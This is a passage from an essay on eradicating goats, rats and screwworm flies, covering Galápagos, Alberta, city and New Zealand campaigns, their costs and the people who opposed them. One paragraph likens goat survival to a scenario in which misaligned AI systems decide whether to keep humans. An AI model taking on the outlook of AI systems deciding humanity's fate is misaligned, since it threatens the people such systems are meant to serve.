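By January 2005 goats were scarce all over Isabela, and the team switched to using Judas goats, which are captured goats released with radio collars. Goats dislike being alone, so a Judas goat goes looking for others. A couple of weeks later the hunters follow the radio signal, shoot every goat with it, and leave it to find another group. The team released more than 700 Judas goats, two or three kilometres apart, and checked on them 5,470 times over 465 days. They shot 3,439 wild goats that were with Judas goats and another 1,085 that they came across along the way. When Judas goats found only each other, the hunters moved them to empty areas, and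 eventually there were no wild goats left to find.

An Australian study, *Aerial Survey Methodology and the Cost of Control for Feral Goats*, suggests why the switch came when it did. In western Queensland, the cost of shooting a goat from a helicopter stayed nearly constant until fewer than one goat per square kilometre remained, then rose sharply. On an island the size of Isabela, that density would be about 4,600 goats, very close to the number that the Judas operations killed. The match is partly luck, since much of Isabela is bare lava with no goats.

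#### Why sterilised females worked better

Unsterilised female Judas goats were often pregnant or soon became so, and a pregnant goat leaves the herd to give birth, which stops the search. Fertile males could breed with the surviving goats. *Increasing the efficacy of Judas goats by sterilisation and pregnancy termination* (Campbell, Baxter and colleagues, 2005) describes operations that sterilise goats of either sex without removing their interest in mating, and that are simple enough to perform in the field.

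That interest made a difference in a small trial on the island of Pinta, where intact males joined up with an average of 14.5 goats each and castrated males with only 1.7. Females averaged 2.8, but the comparison is unfair to them because most arrived after the hunters had killed nearly all the other goats.

Campbell then looked for a way to make females search for longer. A female in heat seeks out males, and they seek her out, but she is normally in heat for only a short time. In farm experiments, Campbell, Baxter and colleagues (2007, *Development of a prolonged estrus effect for use in Judas goats*) found that sterilising a female and giving her a hormone implant kept her in heat at least 82 times as long as an untreated one, and that the effect could last more than 180 days. The team called these animals Mata Hari goats, after the spy. They were especially good at drawing out lone males,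 which, according to the University of Queensland's *Mata Hari Judas females*, tend to be the ones that avoid hunters and traps.

Bocci reports that Mata Hari goats performed 1.5 times better than other Judas goats, a useful but modest gain. In a WIRED profile, Campbell himself dismissed the technique as an "incremental innovation".

### What the last thousand goats cost

The clearest figures are in *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos* (Cruz, Carrion and colleagues, 2009), which puts the cost of removing the island's goats at about $6.1 million. The last 1,000 goats, just over 1% of the total, cost $2.0 million, or $2,000 each, compared with about $50 each for the others. The cost kept rising within that last thousand, and the final few goats cost more than $10,000 each.

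The team spent another $467,064 on monitoring to confirm that no goats remained. Removing the last 1,000 and making sure they were gone therefore took nearly two fifths of the money.

Brennan-Marquez expects a cost curve this steep to discourage a stronger party, but it didn't discourage the organisers. They knew the last animals would be expensive and paid anyway, because the first $4 million would have achieved nothing lasting if those animals had survived. They also spent part of the money on the Mata Hari goats to flatten the curve. Some methods even reverse it. The sterile insect technique, which floods an area with sterilised insects so that most wild matings produce no offspring, gets cheaper as the target becomes rarer.

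### If the hunters had stopped early

Suppose the Santiago team had stopped with 1,000 goats left and saved about $2.5 million. If the goats then grew by 75% a year, they would have needed

ln(79.6) / ln(1.75) ≈ 7.8 years

to get back to 79,579. In practice it would have taken somewhat longer, because breeding slows as food runs short, but within a decade or so the island would have been back where it started.

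The park could instead have held the population at 1,000 by shooting 750 goats a year. Whether that would have been cheaper than eradication depends on the cost of shooting each goat. At $2,000 each, the average for the last thousand, control would have cost $1.5 million a year, and eradication would have paid for itself in under two years. At $100 each, the top of the range for most of the campaign, control would have cost $75,000 a year, and eradication would have taken 33 years to pay for itself. The true cost was probably somewhere between. A thousand goats on Santiago is still more than one per square kilometre, and the Queensland evidence suggests a cost nearer the lower figure at that density, but these goats had learned to hide. The financial case for eradication was therefore not overwhelming. The better argument was that control has to continue for ever, and that even 1,000 goats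 would have kept eating rare plants.

The goat campaign on Pinta, an island of 5,940 hectares, is an example of stopping early. *Eradication of feral goats Capra hircus from Pinta Island, Galápagos, Ecuador* (Campbell, Donlan and colleagues, 2004) traces the 30-year campaign. Hunters reported killing 41,390 goats between 1971 and 1979, more than half of them in 1972. They put in less effort as goats became rare, when they needed to put in more. Relying on the hunters' word, managers wrongly declared the island free of goats in 1985 and again in 1990, even though the hunters had still been shooting goats on the last trip before each announcement. In 1999 a retrained team killed the remaining 65 in two trips. The effort from 1999 to 2003, including monitoring, cost $72,000.

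Campbell and colleagues blame the delay entirely on the lack of monitoring and say money was not the problem. The goats on Pinta never returned to their old numbers, presumably because hunters kept visiting now and then. The managers thought the goats were already dead, so nobody had chosen to spare the survivors.

On San Clemente, the United States Navy removed about 91% of the goats by helicopter and left the rest on difficult ground, according to Daly's *Eradication of feral goats from small islands*. Keegan and colleagues (1994) found that the goats bred faster in response to the hunting and were still there after the Navy had removed more than 28,000. Lawsuits interrupted the campaign several times, but the Navy eradicated the goats after about 20 years.

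### People who wanted goats on the islands

In the Galápagos, opposition came mostly from people who used goats, rather than from animal protection groups as on San Clemente. Farmers and fishermen had hunted the goats for generations, and goat stew is a local dish. Bocci spoke to a farmer who bought goat meat from hunters to support them. Residents asked to recover and sell some of the meat, but the organisers left the carcasses to rot so their nutrients would return to the soil.

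Some of the project's own hunters had doubts. Bocci found that hunters on Santiago recorded goats as killed when they had let them go, until managers demanded a piece of ear from each animal. During later culls on Santa Cruz, an inhabited island, hunters secretly spared pregnant females and young. One told Bocci that he accepted killing goats, but "eradication seemed like too much".

Some people have deliberately put goats back on cleared islands. Carrion and colleagues count at least nine such reintroductions since 2000. Fishermen released some of the goats as food and others to put pressure on the national park, which also regulates fishing. The park's catch limits had led to violent protests. In 2004 fishermen stormed its offices, and protesters at one demonstration threatened on a sign to release goats on Fernandina, the only large island that had never had introduced grazing animals.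 In 2008 somebody left a goat on Wolf Island, more than 100 kilometres from the nearest inhabited island. Rangers, one of whom told Bocci that the goat "was a message", sailed out and shot it.

Releasing a few goats takes a boat and very little money, but removing them costs far more. Monitoring Santiago and removing the six goats that people released there in 2009 cost $32,393. But the recorded cost of dealing with reintroductions across the whole archipelago was about $267,000, roughly 2% of the $12 million that the park and its partners had spent on removing goats. When the project ended, the park also left 266 sterile Judas goats on Isabela, partly to find any newcomers.

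This division among people saved goats in some places and only delayed their removal in others. On Santiago, the reluctant hunters let some goats go, and their colleagues killed them later. Goats reintroduced to uninhabited islands did not last long either, because the people who released them did not stay to protect them. Goats did better where people lived. Carrion and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the archipelago was quickly becoming free of goats. According to Bocci's 2017 article, residents blocked the plan to remove them all, and goats still lived on Santa Cruz, San Cristóbal and southern Isabela, all of which have towns or farms. Floreana, which has about 150 people, is an exception, since the park cleared its goats between 2006 and 2009.

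If several misaligned AI systems disagreed about whether to keep humans, human survival might similarly depend less on how many were in favour than on whether one of them controlled a place where humans lived. That system's reasons would matter too, since the islanders who kept goats from disappearing wanted to go on hunting and eating them.

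## Rats where people live: Alberta, large cities and New Zealand

Goats survived in the inhabited parts of the Galápagos because some residents wanted to keep them. Hardly anyone wants wild rats, yet they live in nearly every city in the world. The main exception is Alberta, a province of almost five million people in western Canada, which has kept them out for more than 70 years. New Zealand is trying to remove rats from the whole country, including its large towns and forests.

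The main rat in all these places is the Norway rat, or brown rat, the species that people cleared from South Georgia. Attitudes to it are also much the same, so dislike alone cannot explain why rats are absent from Calgary but common in New York.

### Alberta's decision in 1950

Norway rats reached the east coast of North America in about 1775 and moved west as people settled the land. According to the Government of Alberta's *History of rat control in Alberta*, the rats entered Saskatchewan, the next province to the east, in the 1920s and crossed it at about 24 kilometres a year. In the summer of 1950, health workers studying plague in ground squirrels found rats on a farm just inside Alberta. The government worried at first that rats would spread plague, and decided to halt or at least slow their advance. It soon handed the job to the Department of Agriculture, which had crops and stored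 grain to protect.

Alberta's Agricultural Pests Act of 1942 required every person and municipality to destroy any animal the minister declared a pest and to keep it from becoming established. If they failed to, the province could do the work and bill them. The minister declared rats a pest in 1950, and an amendment that year made every municipality appoint a pest inspector.

Most Albertans had never seen a rat, so the province sent preserved specimens to its agricultural offices, held meetings and handed out posters. Works in Progress' *How Alberta eradicated rats* (2026) describes an official who denied that his town had rats and offered to eat any that turned up, until someone brought him a bushel of them from the local slaughterhouse. Some Indigenous people removed the bait because the poisons they knew, such as strychnine, were dangerous to humans. By then the province was using warfarin,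 a newer poison that is much safer for people, and a pest officer ate oats laced with it at local meetings while he talked about rats.

Officials held off prosecuting anyone until 1955. In 1956 they issued 17 formal notices and won three convictions. They have never issued more than seven notices in a year since. One farmer paid a C$25 fine for ignoring repeated warnings.

### The zone along the border

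William Lobay, a crop protection supervisor, had the idea of concentrating on the strip of land where rats were arriving. This strip, the Rat Control Zone, runs 600 kilometres along the Saskatchewan border and is 29 kilometres wide. It covers less than 3% of the province, based on figures in *Norway rat exclusion in Alberta* (1998) by Bourne, who managed the programme for decades. Inspectors regularly visited every farm, rubbish dump and other likely site in the zone, whether or not anyone had reported a rat. They laid bait, pressed owners to clear away food and shelter, and destroyed any rats they found.

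Rats nearly became established in Alberta before this system was running. By the autumn of 1951 there were 30 known infestations along 180 kilometres of the border, and by 1952 rats had reached 50 to 60 kilometres inside the province in three places. Alberta had no experts of its own, so it hired a pest control firm. Between June 1952 and July 1953, workers put 63,600 kilograms of arsenic powder under 8,000 buildings on 2,700 farms.

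The arsenic poisoned livestock, poultry and pets for at least two to five years afterwards. Some residents did not know the powder was arsenic, and others had allegedly heard that it hurt only rodents. The province stopped using it because it was dangerous and expensive. It cost C$152,670, more than the province spent on rats in any later year until 1978. But the poisoning pushed most infestations back to within 20 kilometres of the border, which gave the province time to train its inspectors.

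Clearing the zone then took decades. The Government of Alberta's *Keeping Alberta rat free* includes some of the later figures, given by Phil Merrill, who ran the programme until 2020.

| Year | Known infestations in the border zone |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 1 |
| 1955 | 573 |
| 1956–1959 | 394 to 637 a year |
| 1963 | about 300 |
| about 1980 | 15 to 20 |
| 2000 | 0 |
| Recent years | 1 to 5 a year |

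The early rise probably reflects better searching as well as more rats. The border zone had hundreds of infested farms for a decade. The Wildlife Society, an American organisation for wildlife professionals, describes Alberta as never having had a serious infestation, which is true only of the interior.

### Why geography helped

Norway rats in Canada depend on people. They cannot survive in natural areas or through winter in open fields, so uninhabited land blocks their spread at no cost. Alberta has the Rocky Mountains to the west, forest to the north and thinly settled grassland to the south. Rats spreading south along the eastern border stopped in 1953 when they reached the nearly empty Cypress Hills, and those spreading north stopped in 1958 at the forest near Cold Lake.

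Even in the east, where rats could get in, conditions were poor for them. Karen Wickerson, who now runs the programme, told The Wildlife Society that rats can travel up to five kilometres overland, but many farms along the border are farther apart than that. Snow covers the province for about half the year. There are also far fewer farmsteads than in 1951, and steel granaries and concrete floors have replaced wooden buildings that rats could burrow under.

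It is therefore hard to say how much of the decline was due to the inspectors. The best comparison is Saskatchewan, which has similar winters and farms but began its programme in 1963, some 40 years after rats arrived. According to Works in Progress, Saskatchewan spends about C$1.2 million a year on rats and still suffers more than C$15 million a year in agricultural damage. Alberta spends about C$500,000 and has almost no damage. By 1963 rats were already living all over Saskatchewan's farmland, so the province had no chance of holding them at a short border. Bourne thinks Alberta would probably have failed too if rats had spread beyond the zone.

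Alberta saved a great deal of money by acting early, because a barrier has to cover only the edge of the land it protects, while control has to cover all the land where the pest lives. Gulf News' *How Alberta in Canada became rat free for 70 years* reports that in 2004 the government-funded Alberta Research Council put the benefit of keeping rats out at more than $31 million, apparently per year. That estimate may be too high, but even the Saskatchewan damage figure would justify Alberta's spending many times over.

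### Is Alberta really free of rats?

In *Alberta's Rat Control Program*, the provincial government defines "rat-free" as having no resident rat population, though rats still get in. Bomford and O'Brien would not call this eradication, because Alberta must keep paying for its barrier as long as Saskatchewan has rats.

Most rats that enter Alberta now arrive on vehicles, so they can turn up far from the border. The Government of Alberta's *Rat prevention and control* lists between 23 and 31 confirmed rats a year from 2020 to 2023. In 2025 there were 47, from a record 875 reports, Wickerson told Washingtonian in *A Canadian Province Is Winning the War on Rats* (2026). The increase since 2023 may just reflect more reporting, because the number of reports also nearly doubled and the share that turned out to be rats stayed at about 5%. Most of the other animals reported were muskrats or mice.

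At C$500,000 a year, Alberta spends more than C$10,000 for each confirmed rat. The Galápagos park paid about as much for the last few goats on Santiago, but only once, while Alberta pays every year. This seems like a bargain to most Albertans because it comes to about ten cents per resident.

Alberta's response to a single rat can seem out of proportion. In September 2026 someone found a dead rat near Bowden, a small town between Calgary and Edmonton, and the town called in the provincial team (Franklin, 2026, *Dead rat found in Bowden, Alta.; officials call in Rat Patrol*). The province objects to rats that could start a wild population, including pets, which are illegal. Wickerson's team once identified an owner from Instagram pictures, one of which showed her car's licence plate. The team gives owners a few days to get a pet out of the province, and in two cases the rats found new homes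 in Saskatchewan and British Columbia. Zoos, universities and research institutions may keep rats.

Alberta has had more difficulty where rats found plenty of food. In August 2012 workers discovered a colony in a landfill near Medicine Hat, in the south-east. Over about two months, the rat team killed 147 rats and thought that at least as many more had died out of sight, according to Glen (2012), *Alberta eradicates rat infestation near Medicine Hat*. A more recent infestation at two recycling plants in Calgary was still going almost two years after its discovery, as CTV News reported in *Rat infestations at Calgary recycling facilities were discovered nearly 2 years ago*. Trucks kept bringing the rats food that residents had put in their recycling bins, though Wickerson was glad that this gave the rats no reason to leave.

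The province now inspects less often, and only in part of the zone, according to O'Donovan (2026), *How Alberta went "rat free"*. This may be sensible, because it hasn't had more than eight infestations in a year since the 1990s. But it now relies more on the public to spot rats, and few Albertans know what a rat looks like.

Alberta got rid of its rats because the province wanted them gone while removing them was still cheap. Its neighbours could have done much the same. Bourne recalls that officials in other provinces saw rats as a normal risk of farming, like weeds or grasshoppers, and were resigned to living with them. Rats first survived there because nobody in charge cared enough to act, and by the time people did care, there were too many rats to remove.

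### Are rats increasing in cities?

Officials in big cities do care about getting rid of rats. In January 2026 Don Bacon, a Nebraska congressman, said he would draft legislation ordering Washington, DC, to kill all its rats, and added, "I hate them with a vengeance." Washington had about 200 rat complaints for every 10,000 residents in 2024. Alberta had fewer than two per 10,000 in its record year, and nearly all of those were mistaken.

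*Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* (Richardson, McCoy and colleagues, Science Advances, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether cities are reducing their rat numbers. Cities seldom count their rats, so the researchers used public complaints and inspection records. They looked for data in the 200 largest American cities and dropped those that had changed their reporting methods, had long gaps in their records or did not separate rats from other pests, which left 13. They added Toronto, Amsterdam and Tokyo, whose officials or researchers supplied data. The records covered 7 to 17 years and averaged about 12.

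For each city they used a Mann-Kendall test, which checks whether a series tends to rise or fall. The test takes every pair of dates, scores +1 if the later date had more reports and −1 if it had fewer, and adds up the scores:

S = Σ sign(xⱼ − xᵢ), for all pairs where date j is later than date i

Dividing S by the spread that chance alone would produce gives a value z. A large positive z means a steady upward trend.

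Reports rose significantly in 11 of the 16 cities, with the strongest trends in Washington, San Francisco, Toronto, New York and Amsterdam. Reports fell in New Orleans, Louisville and Tokyo, and showed no clear trend in Dallas or St Louis. The test's z value measures how consistently the numbers rose, and it tends to be higher for longer records. Washington's z was three times Boston's, but that does not mean its rats multiplied three times as fast.

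Richardson and colleagues then looked for what the cities with the strongest trends had in common. Five variables together explained 66% of the differences in trend between cities. Warming accounted for about 41% of that explained share, lack of vegetation for 34% and human population density for 19%. By this estimate, warming explains roughly a quarter of all the differences (0.41 × 0.66 ≈ 0.27).

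The suggested reason for the link with warming is that cold keeps rats in their burrows and slows their breeding. If so, the biggest increases should come in winter, but Richardson and colleagues looked for that pattern and did not find it. Sixteen cities are also very few for separating five causes, especially when some occur together, as when dense cities warm faster, which they tend to do. The evidence that rat reports are rising in most of these cities is stronger than the evidence for why. Treating that rise as an increase in rats assumes that complaints track rat numbers. Studies that trapped rats in Chicago, Barcelona and three Dutch cities found that they do, at least when comparing neighbourhoods. It is less certain that people complain as readily from one year to the next.

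A city's wealth had no detectable relationship with its rat trend. This matters more here than the link with warming, because rich cities can afford more pest control, yet their rats seem to have done just as well.

### Why cities cannot get rid of them

New York spends about $4.7 million a year directly on rats, according to Works in Progress, which cites an estimate that the city has about three million of them. The spending comes to roughly 50 cents per resident, several times what Alberta spends per resident, but only about $1.60 per rat. Every campaign described so far that removed a mammal population spent far more per animal.

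The number of rats in a city depends mainly on how much food and shelter there is. Rats eat what people throw away, and they nest in sewers, walls, piles of discarded furniture and the bare soil around street trees. Poison kills rats but leaves the food and burrows for the survivors. New York greatly increased its use of rodent poison between 2014 and 2019, but rat sightings kept rising. An intensive poisoning campaign in Salvador, Brazil, also made little difference.

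The survivors can replace the dead very quickly. A female Norway rat can raise 50 or more surviving young in a year. If half the rats are female and food is plentiful, the population could in principle grow 26-fold in a year. At that rate, people would have to kill over 96% of the rats every year to shrink the population, compared with 43% for feral goats. Rats in a crowded city breed far more slowly because they compete for food, but successful poisoning leaves more food for the survivors.

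Killing every rat at once would avoid this problem, but the results from Henderson Island suggest that this would be hard to do. For a 95% chance of leaving no survivors among three million rats, each rat's chance of escaping would have to be below about one in 58 million. On Henderson, where nobody lives, that chance was about one in a thousand.

Nobody can drop bait on a city from helicopters. Poisons used in cities also build up in the predators that eat the rats, and long use has changed the rats' genetics. Bourne points out that pest officers in rural Alberta can attack a colony with fire, guns and heavy machinery, much of which would be impractical or illegal in a city. They have also moved or torn down buildings to get at rats, which a city could hardly do with every infested building.

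Responsibility for controlling rats in a city is also split among thousands of landlords, shops and households, each of whom can let rats breed and leave the neighbours to deal with the results. Alberta's law makes every owner responsible and lets the province step in, but a legal duty would do less in a city where inspectors could never visit every building. Budgets and political interest also rise and fall. Richardson and colleagues warn that if a city concentrates its efforts in wealthy districts, rats from poorer ones will keep moving in. Alberta also has rats arriving from outside, but the cleared districts would have no empty land around them.

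Some cities have reduced their rat numbers. New Orleans, which had the steepest fall among the 16, sends staff to look for rats before people complain. Tokyo has high standards of cleanliness, and residents post pictures of dirty premises online. In 2023 and 2024 New York began requiring buildings in some districts to put rubbish in containers instead of leaving bags on the pavement, and early figures suggested that rat complaints there might be falling.

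Budapest is the best-known large success. In the early 1970s it began treating the whole city, sewers included, under one contractor. The share of properties with rats fell from about a third to around one in a hundred. Because a single organisation had access to the whole city, it could deal with rats moving between properties. The campaign controlled the rats but did not eradicate them, and the city paid for continued treatment to keep infestation low.

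Richardson and colleagues think most cities are unlikely ever to eradicate their rats. Chelsea Himsworth, who leads research on rats in Vancouver, says that rats are "here to stay" in an interview with Fionda (2026), *Should we learn to co-exist with rats?*. Both are judging whether eradication is possible. People would get rid of city rats if they knew how to do it without poisoning or rebuilding their own homes. They live with the rats in a way that looks like a good example of what Brennan-Marquez calls avoidance, but not because they prefer to.

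Cost is part of the explanation, since better rubbish collection would reduce cities' rats a good deal and many cities have been slow to pay for it. But spending more on the usual methods would not remove the last rats from New York, because the people who want them gone keep feeding them with the city's waste and sheltering them in its buildings.

### New Zealand's national target

New Zealand had no land mammals except bats before people arrived, and many of its birds nest on the ground or cannot fly. In 2016 its government announced Predator Free 2050, which aims to remove the most damaging introduced predators from the whole country by 2050. The original targets were possums, stoats, ferrets, weasels and three species of rat, and the government added feral cats in late 2025. House mice are not on the list, although they also eat native animals and may become more common once the rats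 are gone.

New Zealand covers about 27 million hectares, around 250 times the area that helicopters baited on South Georgia, and no one has attempted an eradication close to that size. James Russell, a conservation biologist at the University of Auckland, and three colleagues estimated in 2015 that it would cost about NZ$9 billion over 50 years. At South Georgia's £92 a hectare, it would cost around £2.5 billion, which is somewhat more than half their figure after converting currencies. This gives their estimate some support, but South Georgia has no permanent residents, so its cost per hectare is a poor guide to the cost in Auckland.

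NZ$9 billion over 50 years averages NZ$180 million a year. The grants the government announced in mid-2026 were much smaller. Auckland received NZ$10 million over five years and Wellington NZ$5.5 million, according to the New Zealand Government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026). The Dunedin area received NZ$3.9 million over three years. Together these grants would pay for less than six weeks at Russell's rate. The government also supports more than 20 other large projects, and thousands of local groups do their own trapping, but the state is not yet spending what a national eradication would require.

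A government-owned company, Predator Free 2050 Limited, used to fund the large projects. The government decided in 2025 to close it and moved its work to the Department of Conservation.

### What New Zealand has achieved so far

The most encouraging result for rat eradication comes from the Miramar Peninsula, a suburban headland in Wellington with about 20,000 residents. The Predator Free Wellington project began work there in 2019 and removed the rats, stoats and weasels over several years. Staff and volunteers placed traps and bait stations throughout the area, including in gardens, so they needed the cooperation of thousands of households. It is easier to keep rats out of the peninsula because it joins the rest of the city by a narrow neck of land, much of it taken up by the airport. Rats can still get in, so the team has to keep watching for them.

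Miramar shows that people can clear rats from a suburb if they organise well enough. It is weaker evidence about cities like New York, because its houses have gardens, the sea surrounds most of it, and it covers only about 1,000 hectares. Harder attempts are only starting. The project is now extending into the rest of Wellington, where there is no similar neck of land to defend, and Auckland's money will pay for that city's first attempt at elimination on the mainland.

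Another project has removed possums from the Otago Peninsula, near Dunedin. The New Zealand Government's *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026) says some of a new grant will go towards keeping them out, through monitoring and quick responses to any that return. The rest will pay for removing possums, stoats and feral cats from nearby areas. The announcement does not list rats for removal there.

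In the forests, most of the work aims to control predators rather than eradicate them. Every few years the beech trees of the South Island produce an enormous crop of seed. Rats eat the seed and multiply, stoats eat the rats and multiply, and then both prey on the birds. This happened in 2026, and the government added NZ$14.1 million for predator control. The New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026) says the money will pay for trapping and for dropping 1080 poison from the air over 367,000 hectares. That is about NZ$38 a hectare. With this addition, the Department of Conservation planned its largest control programme ever for 2026/27, covering a million hectares, only 12% of public conservation land.

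The minister, Tama Potaka, said that such work could "hold the line" until the country reached its predator-free goal. This is a fair description, because the poison protects the birds through a dangerous year, but some rats survive and others come in from untreated forest, so the department has to return after later seed crops. By late 2026 the country had cleared many offshore islands and a few well-placed pieces of the mainland, but it had no proven way to clear the rest. Many supporters hope to do so with new technology such as gene drives, which would spread a harmful genetic change through a wild population.

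### Who objects

Some conservationists doubt that the goal is worth pursuing. Wayne Linklater and Jamie Steer argued in 2018 that eradicating a short list of predators is beyond the country's means, and that the target draws money and attention away from measures that would help native species more. Native species would still face habitat loss and mice, for example. Supporters reply that controlling predators forever is also expensive, which was the best argument for killing the last goats on Santiago. That argument is strong only if eradication is possible. Otherwise, the country will pay for both the failed attempt and the control that follows.

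Other people object to 1080 because they consider it cruel or a danger to dogs, deer and water. They have protested against it for years, and this opposition is the kind of limit on method that Byrom and Parkes had in mind.

New Zealand's case with the Norway rat and the ship rat falls between Alberta's and New York's. The government and a great many citizens want the rats gone. They have not paid the full cost of eradication, but paying it now would not get rid of the rats, because nobody knows how to clear the large forests and cities and keep them clear. The lack of a method is the main reason rats persist on the mainland, though in some places where a method exists, the reason is cost.

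The third species on the list is the Pacific rat, or kiore, which Polynesian settlers brought to New Zealand by canoe. Some Māori, particularly the Ngātiwai people of Northland, regard it as a taonga, or treasure, that came with their ancestors and that they have a duty to look after. They opposed plans to remove it from Hauturu, an island north-east of Auckland that is important for rare birds, but the Department of Conservation poisoned the rats there in 2004. Two much smaller islands, Mauitaha and Araara, became sanctuaries for the kiore. It survives there because people with some influence over the decision asked for it to be spared.

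## The screwworm fly: eradication across a continent and its return

New Zealand has no proven way to clear rats from its mainland, but governments had a method that worked against the New World screwworm, a fly found in the warmer parts of the Americas, across much of a continent. Between 1957 and 2006, the United States and its southern neighbours removed the fly from the southern states, Mexico and Central America. They then held it behind a barrier in eastern Panama, but the fly got past in about 2023 and reached Texas in June 2026.

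### The fly and the damage it does

A female screwworm lays up to 500 eggs at a time in an open wound, according to *Of cattle and humans*, a review of the fly's return. The larvae hatch within a day and burrow into the living flesh. After about a week of feeding they drop to the ground, turn into pupae in the soil and come out as adult flies. The cycle can take as little as two to three weeks in warm, humid weather.

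The screwworm fly can infest almost any break in the skin, including a tick bite, a fresh brand or the navel of a newborn calf. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, reports that where the flies are common, up to 100% of newborn animals can have infested navels. A severe infestation can kill an animal within one to two weeks. The fly also attacks wild animals, pets and people.

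Unlike the rats and goats that people killed on islands, the screwworm is native to its range, which once ran from the southern United States to central Argentina. Governments wanted to eradicate it because it cost livestock owners a great deal of money.

The fly is vulnerable because females generally mate only once. If a female's only mate is sterile, her eggs do not hatch.

### Knipling's arithmetic

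In the late 1930s Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the United States Department of Agriculture (USDA), began to consider how to exploit this. His idea became the sterile insect technique, which depends on factories that can breed and sterilise the pest in huge numbers. In the early 1950s his colleague Raymond Bushland found that a dose of X-rays sterilised screwworms but left them able to mate.

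Knipling worked out on paper what the releases should do. Suppose a region has 1,000,000 wild females and as many wild males, and the factory releases 2,000,000 sterile males in every generation. If F is the number of wild females and S the number of sterile males, the share of females that mate with a fertile male is F / (F + S). The number of females that leave offspring is therefore

F² / (F + S)

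If each of those females leaves one daughter, that is also the number of wild females in the next generation.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Females with a sterile mate | Females that leave offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 66.7% | 333,333 |
| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 85.7% | 47,619 |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 97.7% | 1,107 |
| 4 | 1,107 | about 1,800 | 99.9% | fewer than 1 |

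The population disappears in four generations, or two to three months when the weather suits the flies. The factory releases the same number each time, but the effect grows because the released males have fewer wild males to compete with. An insecticide that killed two thirds of the flies in every generation would work just as well at first, but would take 13 generations to reduce the population below one fly.

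The number of sterile males needed to stop one wild female from breeding rises from three in the first generation to about 1,800 in the fourth. As with poison bait, though, the last round takes no more effort than the first, because the released males find the remaining females. Managers could also cut releases as the wild flies became rarer. If they kept the ratio at two sterile males to each wild male, stopping one female would take three sterile males in every generation, but eradication would take as long as it does with the insecticide.

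In the model, at least, this method is another exception to Brennan-Marquez's claim about rising costs.

#### What the model assumes

The table's figures hold only if the wild population exactly replaces itself when nobody interferes. Sterile and wild flies must also mix completely, so that a female in a remote valley is as likely to meet a sterile male as a female beside the airstrip is. Sterile males must be as good as wild ones at finding and winning mates, and no fertile flies can arrive from outside.

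Steady replacement is the easiest assumption to relax. Suppose each female that mates with a fertile male leaves R daughters instead of one. The next generation then has R × F² / (F + S) females, and the population shrinks only if

S > (R − 1) × F

With R = 5, two million sterile males are too few to reduce a population of a million wild females. The number of females grows to about 1,667,000 in the first generation and keeps growing. With nine million sterile males per generation, the number of females falls to 500,000, then 131,579, then 9,480, then 50, then zero.

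For a given release, a wild population below the threshold S / (R − 1) therefore collapses, while one above it grows. At R = 5, two million sterile males would eliminate a population with 400,000 females but not one with a million. This is why campaigns also used insecticide on wounds and stopped people from moving infested animals, as *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America* notes. Those measures lower both the number of flies and their rate of growth. The threshold also makes it risky to rely on a fixed release for protection, because a modest change in conditions can make a declining population grow.

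### From two islands to Panama

The first field trial was in the early 1950s on Sanibel, a small island off the Gulf coast of Florida. Sterile flies greatly reduced the wild population but did not eliminate it, because mated females kept flying over from the mainland a few kilometres away. Knipling's group needed somewhere more isolated, and in 1954 they tried Curaçao, a Dutch island about 65 kilometres from Venezuela. A low release rate had too little effect, so they raised it to about 400 sterile males per square mile a week, and within a few months the island had no screwworms.

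The campaign in Florida began in 1957. USDA bred the flies in a former aircraft hangar and dropped more than 50 million sterile ones a week from aeroplanes. An unusually cold winter helped by killing the wild flies everywhere except the south of the state. By 1959 the south-eastern states were clear. The campaign cost about $10 million, roughly half of what the region's livestock owners had been losing to the fly every year.

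Texas was harder because it has a land border with Mexico, and flies kept crossing it. Work there started in 1962. According to the Congressional Research Service, USDA declared the rest of the country free of screwworm in 1966, but Texas only in 1982. The worst setback came in 1972, when the United States recorded 95,000 cases.

That same year the United States and Mexico agreed to work together to push the fly south. It was hard to stop along a border of more than 3,000 kilometres, and the land is much narrower further south. A new factory in the Mexican state of Chiapas could eventually produce about 500 million flies a week, and Mexico was free of screwworm by February 1991. *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns*, a history of area-wide work against the fly, gives dates and release rates for the countries south of Mexico.

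| Country | Start | Sterile flies per week | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | Agreement signed December 1986 | 115 million at peak | Free in May 1994 |
| Belize | August 1989 | 24 million at peak | Free in May 1994 |
| El Salvador | October 1991 | 24 million on average | Free in June 1995 |
| Honduras | Late 1991 | Up to 120 million | Free in August 1996 |
| Nicaragua | July 1993 | About 120 million | Last case June 1997 |

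Each of these figures works out to roughly 1,000 flies a week per square kilometre of the country's area, far above the rate on Curaçao. Factory flies compete less well than wild ones, and about half of those released were females. The females were of no use, but the factories had no efficient way to remove them.

Costa Rica followed, and Panama declared eradication in 2006. The campaign cost roughly $1 billion over about half a century. *Morphological and Molecular Characterizations of Cochliomyia hominivorax*, a study of human cases in French Guiana, repeats an estimate that the cleared countries save $1.3 billion a year. Both numbers are rough, and the costs are in dollars from several decades. Even if the savings were a tenth of the estimate, the campaign would have paid for itself long ago.

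Unlike poison bait, the sterile flies did no direct harm to other species. They do not bite, and they mate only with screwworms.

The partners stopped at the Darién Gap, the forested strip where Panama meets Colombia. Planes released sterile flies there every week to stop wild ones from spreading north. The Congressional Research Service describes this permanent barrier as an alternative to attempting worldwide eradication. The fly survived in South America because removing it from such a large continent was a much bigger job, which the countries paying for the campaign did not need to do. The United States could protect its own cattle without it. Some people now argue for making the species extinct.

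#### Outbreaks in Libya and the Florida Keys

Ships and lorries can carry the fly past any barrier. In 1988 it was found in Libya, where it had probably arrived in imported livestock. It had never before become established outside the Americas, and the United Nations feared that it would spread through Africa. From December 1990, aircraft flew sterile flies across the Atlantic from the Mexican factory, eventually as many as 40 million a week. Libya had more than 12,000 animal cases in 1990 and only six in 1991, and the fly was gone by 1992. The operation cost about $80 million.

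In 2016 screwworms appeared among the deer of the Florida Keys, a chain of small islands. Nobody knows how they got there. USDA released sterile flies from Panama, treated animals and declared the outbreak over in March 2017, after the government had spent about $3.2 million. In both places the infested area was limited and a factory had surplus sterile flies.

### Why the barrier failed

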